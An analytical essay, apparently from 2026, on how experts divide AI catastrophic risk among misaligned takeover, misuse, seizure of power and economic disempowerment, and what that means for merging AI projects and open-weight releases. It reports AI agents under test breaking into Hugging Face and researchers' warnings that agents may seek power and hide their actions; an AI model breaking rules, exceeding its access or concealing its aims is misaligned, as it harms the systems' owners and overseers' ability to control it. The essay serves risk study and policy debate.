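In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that 700 agents were involved and that such incidents rose sharply during the year. The same month, leading figures at several AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In the text reproduced by Jack Clark of Anthropic, the signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems.

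The warnings grew blunter in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Hubinger also said "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

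Hubinger's 10% doesn't divide the risk either, since it covers extinction from AI by any route. If he had takeover in mind, it would still imply a high chance of takeover. Greenblatt expects only a quarter of AI takeovers to end in extinction, and at that rate Hubinger's figure would require a 40% chance of takeover. But Hubinger gave no comparable figure from 2023, so we can't tell from his statement whether he had changed his mind.

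Christiano said explicitly that his view had changed. In September, a day after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Raj sets out Christiano's reasons in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano thinks AI may soon fully automate AI research, which could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than there has been since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, could also teach agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought the recent incidents showed that these risks were no longer merely theoretical. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*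 that other well-known researchers supported the Anthropic researcher's warning.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures by Christiano, who went further and told his audience in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the Hugging Face attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those exceptions are large, so the attack is much better evidence that agents will break rules to get what they are after than that they will try to take power over people.

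The table compares his statements with what he said in 2023.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When very powerful AI arrives | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | About a one in three chance within a year, without a slowdown |
| Takeover, with realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% within ten years of powerful AI | "High risk" within three years, no number |
| Takeover, with little or no effort to prevent it | 50%, by systems that humans build | "Something like a coin flip" |
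| Other deaths and irreversible failures | 24% | No number |

The dates in the first row have moved the most. The 2023 figures are from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. The one-in-three estimate is Patel's later summary of Christiano's view and refers specifically to superintelligence able to overthrow a government. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The earlier and later estimates cover somewhat different events, but the direction of the change is clear.

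If powerful AI is expected sooner, takeover in the next few years can become far more likely even if Christiano's estimate of what follows its arrival hasn't changed. With a 15% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and a 22% chance of takeover within ten years of its arrival, the chance of takeover by 2030 is at most about 3%. If the chance of arrival by 2030 rose to 60%, the chance of takeover by then would be at most about 13%. Misalignment's share of the risk would stay at 48%, because war, dystopia and the other risks Christiano counts in those ten years would also come earlier.

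The coin flip applies if developers build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way. In 2023 he already gave 50% for a world where nobody tried to avoid takeover, so this is less of a change than it sounds. He may now expect prevention to achieve less. In 2023 he thought it would bring 50% down to 15% for the systems that humans build. In 2026 he hoped for a probability much lower than a coin flip, but called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. If prevention now brought 50% down only to 30%, and his other figures stayed the same, takeover would make up 37 points of 61, or about 61% of his total instead of 48%. The 30% is hypothetical, but anything he has said since 2023 that bears on the split suggests a larger share for misalignment.

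He also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer and heart disease each cause roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so he must think the chance of dying in an AI accident is at least about a fifth. But he refused to defend any particular figure for takeover, and said someone might reasonably put it at 10%, 50% or 90%.

### Many people still rank misuse first

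The statements of that autumn came mostly from people who work on alignment, many of whom had worried about loss of control for years. Other people's main worries seem to have changed less. Axios reported in July 2026 that it asks almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and that nearly all of them name a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. Axios adds that this isn't a likely scenario, so the answers show what these leaders dread more than what they expect. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either weaponise AI or lose control of it. Its scenarios include a rogue AI that develops biological weapons for malicious people, which could count under either path.

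National security specialists also ranked misuse highest. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to American security. But the survey ran from 30 April to 15 July, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, says in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the incidents with frontier models all came later and would surely have influenced the results.

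One survey did take place after the incidents. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI what they considered its biggest risk over the next ten years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an account in Romanian, gives these results:

| Biggest risk over ten years | Respondents | Examples |
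|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | 37.9% | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation |
| Structural effects | 28.2% | Concentrated power, economic disruption, weaker institutions |
| Misalignment | 20.4% | AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend |

More than four in ten also put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to a French account, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that over half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is probably the same survey, because 39.2% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted to suspend it, a total of 54.9%.

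The 20.4% isn't comparable with the 49% that misalignment scenarios received in the 2020 survey, so the difference doesn't show that misalignment lost more than half of its share. The 2020 respondents worked on AI safety and governance, and they divided the probability of an existential catastrophe. The Cybernews respondents came from many parts of AI research, and each chose one risk, which didn't have to be existential. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an open-ended survey in which 3% named existential risk. Compared with that figure, concern about misalignment would instead seem to have risen nearly sevenfold, mostly because Cybernews offered it as an option.

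The sample is also small. Only 21 people chose misalignment, and with a random sample of this size, the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 28%. The survey is decent evidence that misuse still comes first for a broad group of researchers, as it did for the experts in the Delphi study a year earlier. But it can't show a shift toward or away from misalignment without an earlier survey that used the same question.

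Individual experts also remained divided in November. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises a WIRED article in which AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warned about concentrated power and described the races between countries and companies as fights for dominance. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, cited dangerous pathogens as a risk, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute worried about unreliable AI in nuclear operations.

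Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that the incidents are evidence of AI acting on its own motives. It sees little evidence that the Hugging Face agents did so, and argues that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with software that isn't autonomous. It is right about that damage, which is a good reason not to let one dramatic hack draw attention away from misuse. Whether the agents had their own motives matters less than it seems to, because a misaligned takeover doesn't require an AI with a will of its own.

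### What the incidents should do to a division

Someone can take the incidents very seriously without giving misalignment a much larger share of the total risk. Author B, from the first table, puts the total at 20%, of which misaligned takeover accounts for 5 percentage points. If B doubled that figure because of the incidents and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 25%, and misalignment's share of it would rise from 25% to 40%.

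But Christiano's alarm and Davidson's argument about coups both depend heavily on automated AI research. If B came to expect that automation soon and also doubled the 7 points for seizure of power, the total would be 32%. Misalignment's share of the total would then be 31%, while the share for seizure of power would rise from 35% to 44% and remain the largest.

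## How does the split affect what authors recommend, including on open-weight release?

Some measures reduce several AI risks at once. Better security at AI companies, for example, makes it harder for both terrorists and rival governments to steal a model, so people who divide the risk differently can all support it. Other measures reduce one risk but increase another, so whether they are worth adopting can depend on how large each risk is.

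### One project or several

One measure of the second kind is to merge the leading Western AI projects into one. With fewer competitors, developers might have more time for safety work, but whoever ran the merged project would have no domestic rival able to expose or resist them.

Suppose a merger cuts the chance of misaligned takeover by a fifth and raises the chance of a seizure of power by half. Author A, from the first table, puts these risks at 16% and 2%, so the merger lowers the risk of takeover by 3.2 percentage points and raises the risk of a seizure of power by 1, a net reduction of 2.2 points. Author B puts them at 5% and 7%, so the merger lowers the first by 1 point and raises the second by 3.5, a net increase of 2.5 points. A should support the merger and B should oppose it, although they estimate the same total risk and expect the merger to change each risk by the same proportion.

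The two effects cancel out when takeover is 2.5 times as likely as a seizure of power, because a fifth of the takeover risk then equals half of the seizure risk. A's ratio is 8 to 1 and B's is about 0.7 to 1. The total risk doesn't affect which side an author should take. Someone who gives takeover 0.8% and seizure of power 0.1% has the same ratio as A and should also favour the merger, but it would lower their total risk by only 0.11 percentage points, which might not justify the expense.

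Davidson's 10% estimate for a coup can support either position on the merger, depending on how much of it is counted as existential risk. The three imagined readers who made that conversion got 0.4%, 1.8% and 5.7%, and all three put misaligned takeover at 10%. For them, the merger breaks even at a 4% risk from seizure of power, so the first two should support it and the third should oppose it.

All of this takes the merger's effects as given. The next table varies them.

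| Effect on takeover | Effect on seizure of power | Break-even ratio | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 20% | Up 50% | 2.5 to 1 | 2.2 points safer | 2.5 points less safe |
| Down 20% | Up 10% | 0.5 to 1 | 3.0 points safer | 0.3 points safer |
| Down 5% | Up 50% | 10 to 1 | 0.2 points less safe | 3.25 points less safe |
| Up 5% | Up 50% | None | 1.8 points less safe | 3.75 points less safe |

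A and B disagree only in the first row. In the other rows, their views of what the merger would do matter more than how they divide the risk.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, where Davidson works, gives reasons to doubt that merging Western AGI projects would reduce takeover risk much. Western companies would stop racing each other, but regulation could restrain that race without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

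If the United States pooled all Western computing power, it might gain a lead over China large enough to slow down later, when slowing down matters most. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the American model. A project that politicians had founded to beat China might also be hard to pause.

The direction of the effect on seizure of power is easier to predict. A single project's leaders could keep its best systems for themselves, because they would not have to sell them to keep up with competitors. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty, and the project would probably work more closely with the government. Forethought accepts that good design could help, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a monopoly would offer this access only as long as its rules required it, because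 it would not face the competition that forces companies to offer access to survive.

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration", though it stresses how uncertain this is. Even A should oppose a merger that hardly reduces takeover risk but makes a coup much more likely, as in the third row.

A merger could also affect misuse, because one project might be harder to steal from than several, although it would attract earlier and more serious attempts. If better security cut misuse risk by a third, A would gain another 0.3 points and B another 1 point, which would reduce B's loss from 2.5 points to 1.5.

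One proposal in the online discussion of the note is meant to avoid the trade-off. Only one project would carry out pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The government would forbid that project to sell services or lobby politicians, and private companies would compete to turn its models into products. If this kept the increase in the risk of a coup to 10%, both A and B should support it, as in the second row. But according to the proposal, nobody has yet worked out whether such limits would hold.

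### From the largest risk to the remedy

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. On that view, choosing a more responsible builder wouldn't help, so they want governments to halt development worldwide. Enforcing a halt would give somebody great power, but by their estimates that danger is small in comparison. If a halt cut the chance of AI takeover from 90% to 45% and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship from 5% to 10%, the total risk would still fall by 40 percentage points.

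Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus on who can give orders to powerful AI. They want developers to train systems that refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share access to advanced capabilities so that no small group has them alone. These remedies follow from their argument that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. An AI that refuses an illegal order withholds that cooperation, as a disobedient soldier would. Although they focus on coups, Davidson tentatively ranks AI takeover as the largest risk and emphasises how few people work on coups.

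Critch's choice of work also fits how he divides the risk. He attributes most of his 85% estimate to an economy that stops serving people, and he works on AI for health care, an industry that exists only to serve people.

### Buterin: spread out the defences

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to reduce takeover risk without concentrating power. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) describes his approach as d/acc, short for "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that are better at protecting than at harming, and to favour technologies that spread power rather than ones that let a small elite decide for everyone. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and prediction markets. He compares the defence he has in mind to democratic Switzerland rather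 than to a feudal lord in a castle.

Buterin has put his p(doom) at about 12%. According to PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, this number refers to AI takeover, so it is another well-known figure that covers only misalignment. He seems to have published no estimate for seizure of power. If he accepted the merger's effects in the first row of the table, he would need to put the risk of seizure of power above 4.8% to oppose the merger.

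He takes both dangers seriously in his essays. In 2023 he wrote that AI "could literally cause human extinction", according to BeInCrypto. ForkLog reports that the same year he called a world in which superintelligent AI submits to humans "an incredibly unstable balance". He also worried about centralised control, and mentioned that OpenAI served more than 100 million people with a staff of 500.

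Buterin's approach allows more central control than its name suggests. He would start by making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would build what he calls a global "soft pause" button. The most powerful AI hardware would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. As Bitcoinist describes, these bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, giving people time to prepare.

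The button's design reflects his fear of concentrated power. Several bodies would have to sign, and one set of signatures would cover all the hardware at once, so the signers couldn't stop one company and exempt another. A single government that ran an AI project and also decided who else could have one would be much more dangerous. Someone with Yudkowsky's views might accept the same button but want a far longer pause.

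### Amodei: a remedy for each source

Amodei's January 2026 essay takes the sources of risk one at a time and proposes measures against each. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. thezvi quotes the full list of five sources of risk in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

| Amodei's category | Nearest source | Main remedies |
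|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | Misaligned takeover | Training models to have good values, studying their internal workings, publishing problems, transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | Misuse | Filters that block help with biological weapons, screening of DNA orders, better vaccines and air purification |
| Misuse for seizing power | Seizure of power | No advanced chips for China, AI for democratic armies and intelligence services, limits on surveillance and propaganda at home |
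| Economic disruption | Gradual disempowerment, in part | Better data on jobs, progressive taxes, philanthropy |
| Indirect effects | None | Using trustworthy AI to anticipate problems |

The fourth row only partly fits gradual disempowerment. That section of the essay is mostly about unemployment, but Amodei also worries that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer needs ordinary citizens.

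Amodei's essay gives no probability for any category. He had earlier put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, without dividing it among the categories. In the essay, he says he is probably "substantially" more worried about people using AI to seize power than about terrorists and other small groups using it to cause destruction. He considers misaligned AI a real danger but doesn't think theory alone shows that it is inevitable, or even probable.

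Amodei sees the same kind of trade-off among AI risks as in the merger calculation, writing that "mitigating some of them risks making others worse". Developers need time to make AI safe, but if democracies take too long, an authoritarian state may get ahead. He wants to gain that time by denying China chips and the machines that make them, and then to use part of the lead to proceed more cautiously. His domestic proposals reflect the same fear of dictatorship. He worries, as Davidson does, that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people run an army of drones.

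A larger estimate for misalignment might not have made Amodei support a halt. His main objection in January was that a halt would fail, because authoritarian states would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. He called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". One reader replied that predicting whether countries can cooperate on a slowdown is about as hard as predicting whether alignment will fail, yet Amodei is much more confident about cooperation. That criticism is fair, because there are no good precedents for either a new treaty or a new kind of mind.

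His position on slowing down seems to have softened since. In July he signed the statement on automated AI development, which calls for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Signing it is consistent with his January argument if those tools would supply the enforcement he thought was missing. thezvi, who wants much stronger action, considers the essay's remedies too weak for the danger it describes and thinks its adversarial approach to China makes a good outcome harder to reach.

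### What releasing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and train it further. An open-weight release therefore affects all four risks, and could increase or decrease most of them.

| Source | How release could increase the risk | How release could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, and more people can build on it | Outside researchers can examine the model for hidden goals |
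| Misuse | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do | Defenders can use and adapt the same model |
| Seizure of power | Plotters and foreign states get capabilities they could not have built | Rivals and citizens aren't dependent on one supplier, and outsiders can look for secret loyalties |
| Gradual disempowerment | Cheap AI may replace workers sooner | More people share in the benefits and in control |

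Access to the weights doesn't make everyone equally powerful, because running many copies of a large model takes expensive hardware, and a government can afford far more of it than a citizen can. Release also does less to prevent a coup if the plotters have kept a newer model to themselves.

Suppose a release makes misuse 50% more likely and a seizure of power 20% less likely. For A, misuse rises from 1% to 1.5% and seizure of power falls from 2% to 1.6%. For B, misuse rises from 3% to 4.5% and seizure of power falls from 7% to 5.6%. Total risk rises by 0.1 percentage points for both. A and B disagree about misaligned takeover, but they get the same result because both think a seizure of power is roughly twice as likely as misuse.

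Misalignment matters only if the release changes the chance of takeover. The next table adds that effect.

| Effect of release on misaligned takeover | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up 0.1 points | Up 0.1 points |
| 5% more likely | Up 0.9 points | Up 0.35 points |
| 5% less likely | Down 0.7 points | Down 0.15 points |

Both authors should oppose the release if it makes takeover more likely and support it if outside research makes takeover 5% less likely, though A has more at stake. With different invented effects they could disagree, as they did about the merger. Still, the fact that someone gives misalignment a large share is a poor guide to whether they should want open models.

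### The first round, 2023 to 2024

The best-known early case against releasing the most capable models came from Elizabeth Seger and colleagues in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published in September 2023. They accepted that open-source software, and most open AI models so far, had done a lot of good, but argued that some future models could be so dangerous if misused that the risks of release would outweigh the benefits, since users can remove safeguards and developers can't recall a released model.

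They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. A company can give selected researchers deeper access to a model, or release it in stages and watch for problems. They distinguished access to a model from influence over how companies develop and use AI. The public can gain that influence even if companies don't publish the weights.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, had argued the opposite two months earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict licensing of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to the best models, while everyone else had only limited products. In his view, if AI becomes as powerful as people fear, this unequal access will make power unequal too, and give people a strong reason to steal the closed models. He preferred rules against harmful uses, and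 thought society may be safer if many people can use AI for defence.

The worst case Seger and her colleagues had in mind was one malicious person using a dangerous model, while Howard's was a government or company using one that nobody else had. So far this looks like a dispute about misuse and seizure of power, and how a reader divides the risk between them should help to settle it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They proposed first describing a specific threat, then accounting for existing defences and how easily society could add new ones. When they applied this test to published studies of misuse, they found that most had not shown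 how much risk open models added.

Assessing marginal risk is a good corrective to lists of frightening things a model might do, but its results are temporary. If the models of 2024 added little marginal risk, we can infer almost nothing from that about a model that could coach a beginner through making a virus, and Seger and her colleagues could agree.

### The argument in 2026

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading closed American systems, restarted the argument over whether to restrict open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), dozens of technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government to leave open weights unrestricted. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

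The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open models trail the leading closed models by a few months on cybersecurity. The gap could differ for biological weapons, but if it is similar, safeguards on closed models delay an attacker by only a few months, after which the attacker can download a comparable model without them.

Amodei answered his critics in a statement Anthropic published that month. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He then described two nightmare scenarios. In one, an authoritarian state, most likely China, builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it to dominate other countries or watch its own people. In the other, attackers use powerful open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

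Amodei doesn't think a protectionist ban would prevent either scenario. For the first, he again wants to keep chips from China. He also wants action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would normally allow, and he thinks it can bring them within months of the American frontier. For the second scenario, he wants rules for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

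The same rule would affect open-weight and closed models differently. Amodei has proposed that advanced models go through testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and that the authorities block or reverse the release of those that aren't safe enough. The authorities could order a company to switch off a closed model months after its release, but they would have to judge an open-weight model's safety correctly before release, because they cannot recall the copies.

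The security researcher Niels Provos defended open weights in a June essay that Noqta (2026) describes. He argued that open weights let users keep their data on their own machines, stay with the exact version they have tested and inspect all of a model's written reasoning. He also argued that nobody can take the model away from them by political order. He cited Anthropic's Fable 5, which users had lost overnight, as a cautionary example.

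Provos and Amodei both describe a model that nobody can withdraw. This is dangerous if terrorists have the model, but it protects a government's opponents if the government wants to cut off their access.

Both sides also have commercial interests. Critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its closed models from competition. Amodei concedes that a ban would do this but says it has never been his goal. Some of the letter's signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, open or closed. A company's position is therefore weak evidence of how its leaders divide the risk.

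### Stances that the split does not predict

How authors divide the risk doesn't determine their stance on open-weight release. Several don't fit the expected pattern, in which people who fear concentrated power support release and people who fear misuse or misalignment oppose it.

Amodei is more worried about a seizure of power than about terrorism, yet he opposes the release of dangerous open models. The likeliest explanation is that he most fears a seizure by China. Publishing the weights of the best American model would give it to the Chinese government. Someone who mainly fears a seizure by an American president or chief executive has more reason to want copies of the model that the president or executive doesn't control. Two people could therefore assign the same 7% to seizure of power and disagree about open release because they have different culprits in mind.

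Seger and her colleagues also took concentrated power seriously, but they opposed releasing the most dangerous models because they thought other measures could spread influence over AI at less risk. Howard doubted that regulators could prevent concentration once access was restricted. The two sides disagree about institutions, and could do so even if they thought a coup equally likely.

Buterin supports open models even though his 12% estimate is for AI takeover and he wants people not to rush toward superintelligence. In May 2024 he wrote on social media that open models running on consumer hardware are an important hedge against a future in which a few central servers shape most human thought. He considered such models much less likely to cause doom than the projects of large companies and armies. He was writing about relatively small models, so his position doesn't commit him to supporting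 the release of a superintelligence's weights.

OpenAI is a looser example. The company signed the letter in favour of open weights, and within days its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the statement about pacing AI development, as Willison notes. OpenAI and Pachocki may disagree, but the two views are compatible, because someone can want today's models open and still want governments to be able to slow the development of much more powerful ones.

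People with very high estimates for misalignment may care less about openness than either camp. One reader of Amodei's essay thought misalignment was so bad and difficult that they weren't very worried about bad actors, though they granted that this could change immediately if somebody solved alignment. Someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone would see little added harm in publishing its weights. Releasing weaker models could still matter to them, because it helps more people build the next generation.

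Amodei's own essay shows how an author who treats the risks separately can miss a connection between them. Another reader complained that it never discusses open models, although most of its defences would fail against them. For example, Anthropic's filter against biological weapons can make up nearly 5% of the cost of running a model, and anyone running an open model at home can leave it out. The July statement deals with part of this objection but doesn't explain how the defences would work if a foreign company released a dangerous model anyway.

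### Capability, defence and recall

A model's capability probably matters most. Amodei calls harmless open models a public good, and Seger and her colleagues objected only to the most capable ones, so they could all support releasing a model that is no better at biology than a textbook. Disagreement begins with models that might be dangerous. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the most advanced models already posed cyber risks, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious autonomy risks might come not long after. Someone who expects these capabilities ten years later can support far more releases in the meantime, even if they divide the long-run risk the same way.

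Recommendations also depend on the balance between attack and defence. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up in cybersecurity, where the same model can help an attacker find a weakness or help a defender fix it. He is more pessimistic about biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while new defences would take years even in the best case. Buterin's programme is meant to strengthen defences in advance. If cities had clean indoor air and could produce vaccines within weeks, an open model with some knowledge of virology would be much less dangerous. Amodei supports the same defences but expects less from them.

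The case for caution also depends on how soon someone else would release an equally good model. In Righetti's model, AI that coaches people well in laboratory work raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%. If a company releases such an AI six months before anyone else would have, it adds roughly 0.4 percentage points of risk, half the annual increase of 0.85. If it does so five years before anyone else would have, it adds more than 4 points. Because open models are a few months behind closed ones, one company's restraint prevents less risk than it once did, unless other developers, including those in China, can be persuaded to hold back too.

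That reasoning can also justify a series of bad decisions, because every developer can say that somebody else would soon have released a similar model. Rules that apply to all developers avoid this problem, but only where governments can enforce them.

A company that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it can't withdraw them after release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will discover a serious danger in a model after its release, and that this would add 4 points of misuse risk. In the other 90% of cases, release lowers the risk of a seizure of power by 0.3 points. On average, release then adds 0.4 points and removes 0.27, a net increase of 0.13. If the company could recall the model after only a tenth of the harm had occurred, the 0.4 would fall to 0.04 and release would reduce total risk. Someone who thinks testers would find nearly all such dangers beforehand,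 and so puts the chance of a late discovery at 1%, should favour release even without a recall.
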